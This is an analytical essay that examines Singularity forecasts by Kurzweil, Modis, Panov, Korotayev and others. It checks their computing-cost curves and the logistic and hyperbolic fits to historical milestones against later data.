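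Kurzweil says that even large errors in the brain estimate would move his dates by only a few years, and on his curve this is true. He puts the computation needed to model every neuron and connection in detail at 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times the brain estimate. If a simulation needed that much, the billionfold ratio would come in 2055 instead of 2049. But the delay is this short only if the curve continues to steepen. If price-performance instead doubled every two and a half years, the same error would delay the date by 25 years.

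### Computing costs since 2005

*Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought two orders of magnitude less computing power in 2023 than his formula had forecast. In a recent talk, he gave a figure of 130 billion calculations per second per dollar for a Google computer, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, a level the formula had predicted for 2017. He also mentioned a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is a twentieth of the 10¹⁶ he had expected for 2023.

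The Google computer is a fairer test of Kurzweil's figures than general-purpose chips would be. His 2001 essay based its figures from 2000 onwards on the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he thought would cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary ones. The Google computer is built for AI, so its figure already includes much of that saving.

Other measurements also show a slowdown. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest computing power was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. That means it was doubling every three to five years, while Kurzweil's formula has it doubling about every year. More recent analyses put the doubling time at two to three years. The essay *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* disputes the value of these analyses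 for forecasting. It adds a 2023 graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's plot and finds the trend essentially unbroken since 1900.

This disagreement comes mostly from the scale of the graph. At its launch price of $269 and AMD's stated peak speed, the card provides about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of what the formula gives. A gap of two powers of ten is easy to miss on a graph that spans about twenty, but it is large enough to delay a forecast by many years. The recent slope also matters more for the future than a good fit over the whole century.

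The cascade itself has held up better. The investor's essay *moores law over 125 years* (2023) notes that the lead in computation per dollar passed from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and then to chips designed for neural networks. Different firms led at each stage, as Kurzweil's account would suggest. But all these chips are integrated circuits, his fifth technology. Engineers have improved their designs, while the sixth technology he expected, nanotube or other fully three-dimensional circuits, has not replaced them.

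From the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10¹⁴, price-performance must double about forty times to reach the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil needs for 2045. It would get there in about 2062 if it doubled every year, and in about 2122 if it doubled every two and a half years. Higher spending could achieve the billionfold ratio sooner, since each tenfold increase in spending replaces a little over three doublings. At the slower rate, achieving the ratio in 2045 would require yearly spending of more than a billion times the trillion dollars he assumed.

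### Human-level AI by 2029

The forecast for 2029 requires much less hardware than the one for 2045. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 and ordinary computers costing $1,000 to follow by about 2020. Japan's K computer passed that speed in 2011, only slightly later than he expected. Computers costing $1,000 did not reach it by 2020, but an AI system can run on a large shared machine, so that delay matters less for the 2029 forecast than for the 2045 one.

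Machine intelligence also needs software, and Kurzweil agreed in 2001 that fast hardware was necessary but not sufficient. His main plan was to copy the brain's methods. He said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He concluded that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s, and that computers could then pass the Turing test by the end of the decade. In this test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a machine from a person. Kurzweil has made a public bet on this forecast. His date of 2029 allows a few years for engineers to turn the brain models into a working system, and is not calculated from an equation.

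The neuroscientist David Linden objects that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with gaining biological insight. Data may grow exponentially, Linden argues, while insight grows only linearly. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so nothing shows that the two will arrive together.

A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy charts the strength of chess programs over more than thirty years on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line while computing power grew exponentially, so each doubling of computing power came with a roughly constant gain in rating.

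The pattern in chess counts against 2045 more than against 2029. Steady gains were enough for a computer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and they could carry machines past people in other fields too. But a billionfold increase in computing power is only thirty doublings. If each doubling added an equal step in general intelligence, as in chess, the result would be thirty steps rather than a billionfold gain. Kurzweil's ratio is between amounts of computation, and he needs a further argument to treat it as a ratio of intelligence.

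Kurzweil's plan for the software has largely failed. No one has an effective model of the whole human brain, and engineers built the leading AI systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, not by scanning brains. In the 2001 essay, he had described something like this as another possibility, in which computers would learn to read in the 2010s and then read the world's literature. Although he expected a different method to succeed, he was right that growing computing power would make some method practical. The 2029 forecast remains open, with three years to go.

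Even very capable software may not transform the economy as fast as its hardware improves. In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, Nordhaus (2015) built a growth model in which the result depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs to production. His tests suggested that an economic Singularity was not near, though they predate most of the recent progress in AI.

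### Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil supports his dates with his record as a forecaster. *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* reports his claim, based on his own grading in 2010, that 86 per cent of 147 predictions made since the 1990s were accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Graders can differ widely because many predictions have several parts, and each grader must decide whether a prediction that came true partly or late counts as correct.

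In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 fast wireless internet would be everywhere, computers would have disappeared from view, and glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina. Wireless internet was widespread by then, but people still carried visible computers and looked at screens. A generous grader could give the forecast partial credit, while a strict one could give it none.

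His medical forecasts did worse. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing in the 2010s, which did not happen. *The Power of Ideas* describes a 2003 conference at which James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, expected drugs within fifty years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil predicted them within five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene. Effective weight-loss drugs reached the market later than he predicted and work differently, mainly by reducing appetite. Watson's estimate may still prove too cautious.

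Kurzweil has generally predicted the speed of machines better than how people would use them. Some of his claims about overall progress cannot be checked. He says the pace of technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Doubling every ten years gives closer to 15,000, but the larger problem is that no one knows how to measure a year of progress.

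According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil still forecasts that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that his 2024 book avoids quantified predictions, so checking progress towards 2045 still means using his numbers from 2005.

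## Modis's reading of the same milestones as a curve that levels off

Kurzweil took much of the data for his milestone graph from Theodore Modis, who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland. Modis had collected the data to learn how fast change in the universe was growing. He concluded that change had just reached its maximum and would soon slow down.

### Thirteen lists and 302 dates

Modis first tried a list of 20 milestones he had drawn up with some colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered twelve lists from other sources and added one of his own. One of the twelve, from the biochemist Paul Boyer, had no dates, so Modis supplied them.

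The thirteen lists contain 302 dates. Modis sorted them into periods that are longer further back in time, choosing the boundaries so that each period contained one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28, starting with the Big Bang. For each milestone included, this selection gives the number of years before 2000 and the interval to the next milestone on the full list.

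| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| 3 | Life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 5 | Multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million |
| 9 | First primates, asteroid collision | 55 million | 26.5 million |
| 12 | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million |
| 15 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 |
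| 21 | Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| 24 | Printing, scientific method | 539 | 316 |
| 25 | Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 |
| 26 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 |
| 27 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | not yet known |

The clustering produces some odd dates. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago shares a cluster with later events. Korotayev (2018) suspects in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Modis compiled some of the dates a few years before 2000 and never adjusted them. Such errors hardly matter on a scale of billions of years.

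The most recent milestones are a bigger problem. Of the twelve outside lists, only Carl Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and it puts the whole period into one entry. Modis added his own list partly to fill this gap, so milestones 27 and 28 come from him alone. These two milestones have the most influence on any forecast.

### From intervals to complexity

Modis wanted to measure the growth of complexity, but he accepted that nobody had a satisfactory definition of it. He used the timing of the milestones instead, reasoning that a milestone is more important if it changes more, or if a longer period of calm follows it:

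importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, because the few greatest events in history should be of comparable size. If I is this common importance and ΔT is the interval to the next milestone, the complexity that a milestone adds is

ΔC = I/ΔT

With I set to 1, modern physics adds 1/50 (0.020) and the cluster around nuclear energy adds 1/45 (0.022). Nobody can calculate the internet's figure until the next milestone arrives.

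This number is the same as the macrodevelopment rate, the number of milestones per year. It measures how close together the milestones are in time, and it measures complexity only if the milestones are assumed to be equally important. Taken literally, it means that nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor added nearly 13 million times as much complexity as the first multicellular life.

Modis fitted two curves to these values. He plotted them against the milestone's number, X, because the intervals are too uneven for a simple function of time:

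exponential: ΔC = e^(0.7554X − 23.749)

logistic: ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(X − X₀)))(1 + e^(α(X − X₀)))]

The logistic formula gives the slope of an S-curve, and this slope traces a bell shape. M is the ceiling that total complexity approaches, α sets the steepness, and X₀ is the inflection point. Modis's fit gave M = 0.1375, α = 0.7735 and X₀ = 27.89, which put the fastest change in history around 1990.

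The curve is exponential only when plotted against the milestone number. Each interval is 47 per cent as long as the one before. The interval after the internet is 13.4 years, and all the later ones together add only about 12 more, so infinitely many milestones fit into about 25 years. Plotted against time, the curve is therefore hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity. Korotayev later fitted a hyperbola in time directly to the list and got a singularity date of 2029.

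Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fitted better, at a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. But the 30 per cent level does not rule out the exponential, because if that curve were correct, chance would produce a fit this poor about three times in ten.

The two curves differ clearly only at the last data point, the interval between nuclear energy and the internet. The exponential curve gives 29 years and the logistic curve gives 42, while the interval in Modis's list is 45. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" graph includes the personal computer, in about 1977. If Modis had counted it, the 45 years would have split into 27 and 18, and most of the evidence for a slowdown would have disappeared. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) conceded that the logistic curve's better fit and the position of the last point were "weak arguments".

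### The milestones due since 2000

Modis put more weight on the forecasts. The table gives the intervals from the 2002 paper and the dates from the 2012 chapter. The 2012 dates count from the internet milestone in 1995. The 2002 paper counted from 2000, so its logistic dates are about five years later.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential interval | Exponential date | Logistic interval | Logistic date |
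|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.4 years | 2009 | 38 years | 2033 |
| Second | 6.3 years | 2015 | 45 years | 2078 |
| Third | 3.0 years | 2018 | 69 years | 2146 |
| Fourth | 1.4 years | 2020 | 124 years | 2270 |
| Fifth | 0.7 years | 2021 | 245 years | 2515 |

On the logistic curve, change slows down in the same pattern as it sped up, but in reverse. The tenth interval lasts 10,800 years, about as long as people have farmed. This symmetry comes from the equation Modis chose, since he had no data from a period of decline.

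Twenty years after the original forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that none of the exponential curve's first three milestones had appeared. That conclusion depends on what counts as a milestone. Smartphones, which spread from 2007, and CRISPR gene editing, which biologists developed in 2012, might qualify. In 2012, Modis had argued that people would recognise a true milestone at once, as they had with the internet, and said he could see no candidate. An acquaintance had suggested Facebook, but Modis doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years.

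In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI, big data and social media together as one milestone, which he dates to 2023. Dating the same cluster by the spread of social media, in the late 2000s, would make the exponential curve's prediction for its first milestone correct.

The exponential curve is easier to test at its later dates, which put milestones six days apart by 2022 and infinite change less than a year after that. No plausible list of milestones could match this, so the exponential fit of 2002 has failed, although a hyperbola with a later date for infinite change could still be correct.

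The logistic forecast was also wrong. If AI became a milestone in 2023, it came 28 years after the internet, not the predicted 38. Modis's 2002 curve cannot produce an interval that short, because even at the peak rate of change its milestones are nearly 38 years apart. By Modis's measure, change was faster after 1995 than at its supposed maximum around 1990.

Modis therefore fitted a new curve to 14 milestones in human history, from the domestication of fire to AI. Its ceiling is about a third higher than the old one's. Its turning point, where growth peaks, falls between the internet and AI, or around 2015 if one interpolates between their dates. This is some 25 years later than the turning point he estimated 24 years earlier. The new curve puts the next milestone at about 2050.

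Modis has also changed his estimate of AI's importance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) considered the two comparable, and by 2026 he expected AI to add more. These estimates come from fitted curves because the interval after AI has only begun.

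### Whether every growth curve has a ceiling

Without relying on the milestones, Modis also claims in his 2012 chapter that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of a logistic curve, because whatever multiplies competes for a limited resource.

He then estimates how near the ceiling is. He argues that a process cannot have a serious impact on society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size. So if computing has already reached Kurzweil's "knee", where its effects become dramatic, it can grow only 7 to 14 times more. His examples include American oil, which he puts at 7 per cent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. He allowed Moore's law at most three more doublings, a factor of eight.

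Computing is a counterexample to the rule of a tenth. Computers already mattered to governments and large firms in the 1960s, and the amount of computation a dollar buys has since grown more than a millionfold. The limit of eight was also too low, at least for graphics chips. Intel's Poulson processor, the latest in Modis's chart, had 3.1 billion transistors in 2012. Ten years later, Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion, about 26 times as many.

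According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that the ceiling exists but is so far away that growth will reach it only after the Singularity. Kurzweil also describes a cascade of technologies, but Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Italy's railways spread in three waves and chemists discovered the stable elements in four, and both processes followed an S-curve overall. But Italy has a limited area and there are only so many stable elements, so these examples can't settle Kurzweil and Modis's disagreement about whether technology has a fixed stock of this kind.

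Modis's method has had successes. Using data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of deaths in the United States, when many people feared a much higher share. The share levelled off near that figure in the mid-1990s, before better treatment reduced it.

Modis's forecast of internet use failed because he treated a temporary shortage of networks and income as a permanent limit. In 2005 he announced the end of the "Internet rush", and the 2012 chapter repeats his figures. He put the ceiling at 72 per cent of the population in the United States and not much above 67 per cent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected use to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years. He predicted a second wave in countries such as China and India, but only after about a decade of slow growth. That slowdown did not happen, and by the early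 2020s about two thirds of the world's people were online, including around nine in ten in the United States and the European Union.

More recently he has drawn on physics, in an argument that he published in 2022 and restates in his 2026 paper. Entropy is a measure of disorder that rises as a closed system mixes. When someone pours cream into coffee, the two liquids are easy to describe while they are separate and again once they have mixed completely. The complicated swirls appear in between. Modis treats complexity, C, as the rate at which entropy, S, increases:

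C ≈ dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must rise, peak and fall. Modis admits that this relation depends on his definitions and does not hold in every case. Also, unlike a cup of coffee, human society receives a constant supply of energy from outside, which can maintain or add structure. Modis has no measurements of society's entropy, so he cannot use this argument to date the peak.

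The entropy argument also changes what the bell curve represents. In 2002 the curve showed the complexity each milestone added, so total complexity kept rising towards a ceiling. Under this argument, the curve shows total complexity, which will therefore decline. The intervals between milestones fit both readings.

The physicist Jonathan Huebner put the turning point much earlier. In 2005 he counted the innovations in published chronologies of science and technology, divided them by world population, and found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873. The population is now about six times as large as in 1873, so innovations per person could have fallen by five sixths while the number made each year stayed the same. Economists have since found that research productivity, the return on research effort, is falling too, but total progress can continue if the effort grows.

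### A sum of S-curves for AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied logistic curves to AI alone. Their main data are yearly cumulative counts of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. Because AI has gone through three booms, they added three logistic curves together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave i, aᵢ is the number of systems it eventually adds, mᵢ is the year of its inflection point, and wᵢ sets how long the wave takes. The constant a₀ is the starting level. They chose the values by least squares.

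| Wave | Systems added | Inflection point | Main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 1967–2020 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 2009–2040 |

As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, and its inflection point also fell in 2024. They conclude that the current wave was at its fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. They consider a Singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

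For AI as a whole, the sum of logistic curves, which levels off, fitted the data far better than a plain exponential but only slightly better than a log-periodic power law, which describes growth that accelerates, with oscillations, towards a critical date. Their scores were 168.6 and 168.9 on a measure that penalises extra constants, where lower is better. The gap was much wider for systems from universities, at 87 against 157.

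The forecast also depends on no fourth wave occurring, although Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third ends. Their equation has the same form as Kurzweil's cascade, with a second wave about 4 times the size of the first and a third about 26 times the size of the second. It cannot predict when the next wave would come or how large it would be. A count of systems also does not measure what they can do. Developers could release fewer notable systems each year while each became much more capable.

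### Ceilings estimated too early

When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is the same percentage below the exponential it initially followed. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the gap is 1 per cent, so a forecaster whose data have errors of 5 or 10 per cent cannot tell whether the ceiling is a hundred times the present level or a thousand. The gap reaches 50 per cent at the inflection point, and only the slowdown after that point gives direct evidence of a limit.

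Modis's own work on world population shows how large the error can be. He fitted a logistic curve to figures since 1950, and it levelled off at around 9 billion. Another curve, fitted to the past two thousand years in fifty-year steps that were too coarse to show the recent slowdown, gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, nearly two hundred times as high. Even with his margin of 75 per cent either way, the minimum was more than 400 billion. He didn't dismiss the estimate, because the physicist Cesare Marchetti had calculated that the Earth could support about a trillion people.

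The forecasts of a peak in complexity and in AI share a weakness. Each of the three curves turns just after its data stop, so none includes a measurement from the declining side. In 2002 Modis's last usable data point was milestone 27, and his curve peaked at 27.89. In 2026 the last point was number 13 on the shorter list, and the peak came at 13.71. The AI counts end in 2023, and their inflection point falls in mid-2024. On Modis's latest curve, the first two measurements from the declining side will be possible in about 2050 and 2085.

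## Panov's and Korotayev's hyperbola of evolutionary transitions

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a list of milestones similar to Modis's at about the same time, using other sources. He found that the time left before a limiting date shrinks by a nearly constant factor from one milestone to the next. Andrey Korotayev later fitted almost the same hyperbola to both men's lists. This work is part of Big History, the study of the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous sequence. Scholars in the field disagree about what the pattern means. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire mention three readings: an approach to a technological singularity, a logistic curve that levels off, and no pattern.

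### Panov's biospheric revolutions

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, treats biological evolution and human history as a single process, divided by "biospheric revolutions". He numbers them from 0, the origin of life, to 18, the information revolution of about 1950. A Russian version of the list adds a twentieth event, the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Panov says that no exact method exists for choosing such events, and that any of his dates could move by up to 30 per cent without affecting the analysis. His formula is

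t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

where t_n is the date of transition number n, T is the length of the whole process, and t* is the date at which the transitions pile up. With each transition, the time left before t* is divided by α. Panov's fit gives α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

If T is 4 billion years, the age of life, the first transition after the origin of life comes 1.5 billion years before 2004 (4 billion divided by 2.67). Dividing by 2.67 again puts the second transition 561 million years before 2004. The table compares some of these results with Panov's dates, using the midpoint where he gives a range.

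| No. | Transition | Panov's date (years before 2004) | Formula (years before 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million | 561 million |
| 4 | Mammals succeed dinosaurs | 66 million | 79 million |
| 6 | First hominids | 4.5 million | 11 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
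| 12 | Farming | 10,500 | 30,500 |
| 14 | First empires, Axial Age | 2,750 | 4,270 |
| 16 | Printing, manufacture | 504 | 600 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 174 | 225 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 54 | 84 |

The formula works well for the first three transitions. After that it is often wrong by a factor of two or more, and it puts farming nearly three times too far back. A T of about 2.7 billion years would reduce the typical error but date the origin of life 1.3 billion years too late. These errors look small on Panov's graph because its logarithmic axis runs from tens of years to billions, but they are large for anyone who wants to date a particular event.

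Panov concluded that humanity was living near the end of a four-billion-year cycle. He warned that the formula could not support serious predictions about the far future or the very distant past, and he did not take literally its implication that infinitely many revolutions would occur before t*. Even the latest date within his margin of error for t* passed in 2019.

He nevertheless used it to estimate how long the chemical evolution that led to life took. Extending the series back one step gives 5 to 7 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. On Earth, this stage seems to have taken less than 200 million years. Panov hypothesized that the chemistry had developed on planets around older stars and that life then reached the Earth through space. But the short interval on Earth could equally mean that the series does not extend that far back.

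Panov cites three earlier scholars in support. Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist and historian, proposed in 1996 that life and technology accelerate by a factor of about 3 because the outputs of one biological or technological stage become the inputs of the next. Panov accepts this explanation, though the numbers can't be derived from it. The physicist Sergei Kapitza found a factor of 2.5 to 3.0 for human evolution, and the historian Igor Diakonov expected a "singularity of history" in the near future.

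Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Panov took his periods of human history from Diakonov and Kapitza, so their similar results do not independently confirm his. Small differences in α also compound over successive transitions. With T at 4 billion years, the eighteenth transition would fall 10 years before t* with Snooks's factor of 3, and 84 years before t* with Panov's 2.67.

### One hyperbola for two lists

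In 2018, Korotayev turned the intervals in both lists into macrodevelopment rates, in milestones per year. He then fitted the equation

y = C/(t* − t)^β

where y is the rate, t is the year, and C, t* and β are constants. For Modis's milestones he used the version that Kurzweil had reproduced, which leaves out the Big Bang.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
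| t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of variation the curve accounts for, so both fits are nearly perfect by this measure. Because β is so close to 1, Korotayev dropped it, leaving the plain hyperbolas 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

To show what the first equation means, Korotayev rounds 2.054 to 2. In 29 CE, 2,000 years before the singular date, the rate is 2/2000, or one milestone per thousand years. In 1829 it is 2/200, or one per century. It reaches one per decade in 2009 and one per year in 2027.

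Korotayev uses this result to correct Kurzweil, who called the acceleration exponential. Kurzweil's 2005 book shows the curve 1/x, labelled as a mathematical singularity, a few pages after the milestone graph. Korotayev is puzzled that Kurzweil did not notice that the milestones follow the same curve. Kurzweil's points form a straight line on a log-log graph, which fits a hyperbola rather than an exponential.

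The data support Korotayev here. In Modis's list, the rate of change rises by a factor of about 16 million between the origin of life and the Industrial Revolution, which is 24 doublings in 4 billion years. An exponential through those two points would double once every 167 million years, so the rate of change in the Stone Age would be almost the same as in the nineteenth century.

### Two lists with no shared sources

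Korotayev at first doubted both lists, and he still has many complaints about how Modis and Panov described, selected and dated their milestones. He began to take the pattern seriously when the two lists gave nearly the same equation despite having so little in common.

Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work. Modis used Western sources in English. Panov's original Russian paper has 30 references: 18 Russian works, 9 Western works in Russian translation and 3 works in English. None of these are among Modis's sources. Panov's English paper added articles from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev took the dates from the Russian version.

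The lists also differ. Modis's list has 27 milestones in the version Korotayev used, and Panov's has 20. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Both have an event in about 1950, but Modis's combines nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, while Panov's is the shift of most workers in industrial countries from material production to information and services.

Korotayev adds the 1960 population equation as a third case, since its exponent is 0.99 and its singular date is also close to 2027. In a footnote he warns against taking the match between the dates too seriously, because much of it is coincidence.

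That warning deserves more prominence because Panov and Korotayev worked from nearly the same dates, yet Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027. Changing the method moved the result by 23 years, so the two-year difference between Korotayev's results is weak evidence of how accurately either list fixes a date.

The near-identical exponents are also less surprising than they look. If the time left always shrinks by the same factor, as in Panov's formula, each interval takes up the same share of the time left. The rate is then inversely proportional to the time left, so β must be 1. The exponent therefore reflects only the regular shortening of the intervals. Both lists show that regularity, but similar habits in choosing milestones could have produced it even though the two men used separate sources.

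### Slowdown or break

Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of Big History, took the hyperbola more literally. He wrote that researchers who extended it agreed almost unanimously that the curve becomes vertical around the middle of the twenty-first century, when the intervals between transitions shrink to zero. He expected a deeper change than the adoption of farming or the rise of modern society.

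Korotayev replies that no such agreement existed. Snooks had not calculated a singular date, and Kurzweil had not extended his milestone curve. Panov had calculated one, but it was 2004, well before mid-century. In an earlier calculation, from 2001, Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 and treated the years after it as a period of slowing evolution.

Korotayev reads the singular date as a sign of an inflection point. He bases this on world population growth, which followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s and then slowed, decades before the hyperbola's singular date. He expects the pace of milestones to slow in the same way and thinks the slowdown has already begun.

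Neither milestone list can show whether a slowdown began in the 1970s, because the last rate in each list covers an interval that started in about 1950. The evidence for a slowdown comes from population, economic growth and other data outside the lists.

The years since 1995 count against extending the hyperbola unchanged. If the sequence continues from the internet milestone that Modis places in that year, Korotayev's equation puts the next four in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts only one, AI, in 2023. Someone with looser criteria might count others, but four changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in fifteen years would be hard to miss.

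### A second wave ending in 2106

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020), in *Dynamics of Technological Growth Rate and the Forthcoming Singularity*, applied the method to technology alone. They counted technological transitions over the past 40,000 years and again found that they fit a hyperbola, with an R² of 0.99. Using only past transitions, they calculated a singularity date of 2018. Adding the transitions they expected in the future moved the date to about 2106.

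The future transitions come from Leonid Grinin's theory of production principles, which divides history into long technological cycles. Korotayev described it in an interview with IQ.HSE, a site of HSE University in Moscow. The hunter-gatherer cycle lasted 30,000 years, the agrarian cycle 9,400 and the industrial cycle 525. The current "cyber" cycle began in 1955 and should last 135 to 160 years. Each cycle has six phases that each take a fixed share of its length, so the length of a cycle determines the dates of all its phases.

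On this theory, a new phase begins around 2030 and brings faster progress, led by medicine because the world's population is ageing. Grinin and his co-authors expect the acceleration to last until the 2070s, and then expect an older society to slow innovation towards the end of the century. Korotayev gives the 2106 date a margin of 20 to 30 years.

The later date, 2106, follows largely from the theory, since a cycle that starts in 1955 and lasts 135 to 160 years ends between 2090 and 2115. The past cycles are also little help in estimating the length of the present one. The second was about a third as long as the first, but the third was only an eighteenth as long as the second.

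Korotayev said in the interview that the singularity of 2018 had already happened, that the world was now decelerating, and that the boom of the 2030s would not exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. He also said that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields of AI.

Five years later, in 2025, Korotayev made a very different forecast with Akaev and Ilyin. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, they gave a probability "close to one" that human-level AI would arrive between 2027 and 2029. Their stated reason is that these dates coincide with those of the evolutionary singularity. They expect a turning period of 15 to 20 years, in which people and AI could together become the main force of development.

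A coincidence of dates cannot support such a high probability. The milestone equations contain nothing about AI, and Korotayev had earlier said that they gave no reason to expect a huge acceleration of technology near the singular date. Human-level AI may still arrive by 2029, but a forecast that it will has to be based on evidence about AI.

### A model of recombination

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) propose a mechanism, which they first published in 2024, to explain why milestones would follow the fitted curve. They start from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things arise when existing ones combine. Three elements can form seven combinations, counting single elements, and ten can form 1,023, so the number of possibilities grows much faster than the number of elements.

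Let M be the number of milestones so far. Bellina and colleagues assume that any set of existing milestones can contribute to the next one, but that larger sets succeed less often. A set of i elements gets the weight qⁱ, where q is between 0 and 1. Adding up all the sets gives almost exactly (1 + q)^M, so

dM/dt = νe^(βM), with β = ln(1 + q)

where ν sets the time scale. (This β is a new constant, unrelated to Korotayev's exponent.) Each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + q. If y is the rate dM/dt, it follows that

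dy/dt = βy², and therefore y = 1/[β(t* − t)]

This is Korotayev's hyperbola, with C = 1/β. The fitted β is 0.513 for Modis's list and 0.608 for Panov's, so C is about 1.95 and 1.64, fairly close to Korotayev's figures.

Recombination could produce this curve, but so could any process in which each milestone multiplies the rate by a constant. It is also unclear what it would mean for milestones such as the Cambrian explosion and the fall of Rome to combine. Bellina and colleagues also studied United States patents, where inventors do combine existing technologies. The number of patents has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, with no finite-time singularity. They explain this with the same mechanism, because the number of technological categories available to combine grew only steadily for most of that time.

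Their fits give different singular dates from the earlier ones.

| Fit | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | – | 2004 ± 15 |
| Korotayev | 2029 | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 | 2016 ± 3 |

The date 2058 is wrong because Bellina and colleagues counted Modis's milestones back from 2020, while Modis counted them back from 2000. This makes the whole list twenty years too late. The corrected date is 2038, but the two lists still give dates 22 years apart.

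Their method also depends heavily on the last interval in each list, because they divide its length by β and add the result to its starting year. For Panov's list the interval is about 40 years, from 1950 to the collapse of the communist bloc, which gives 1950 + 40/0.608, or about 2016. Someone who did not consider that collapse a biospheric revolution, and instead ended the interval with AI in 2023, would get about 2070 with the same β.

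Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous. If the model advances in fixed time steps, M is finite after any number of steps. Because real systems consist of discrete units and events, they conclude that the singular date does not indicate when growth must slow. A slowdown would come from limits such as scarce resources, which the model omits.

They are right that the fixed-step version never reaches infinity, but it soon reaches rates that are just as impossible, so the pattern must still break. With β at 0.513 and steps of one year, a rate of 2 milestones a year becomes nearly 100 after two steps and more than 10²³ after three.

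To forecast, they use a different discrete version, which moves from one milestone to the next. It puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, or in 2025 and 2045 once the twenty-year mistake is corrected. They point out that the second milestone falls after the continuous model's singularity. But the discrete version also has a singularity, at a later date, because each interval is about 66 per cent as long as the one before and infinitely many milestones therefore fit in before about 2103, or 2083 after the correction.

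### Population and the pace of milestones

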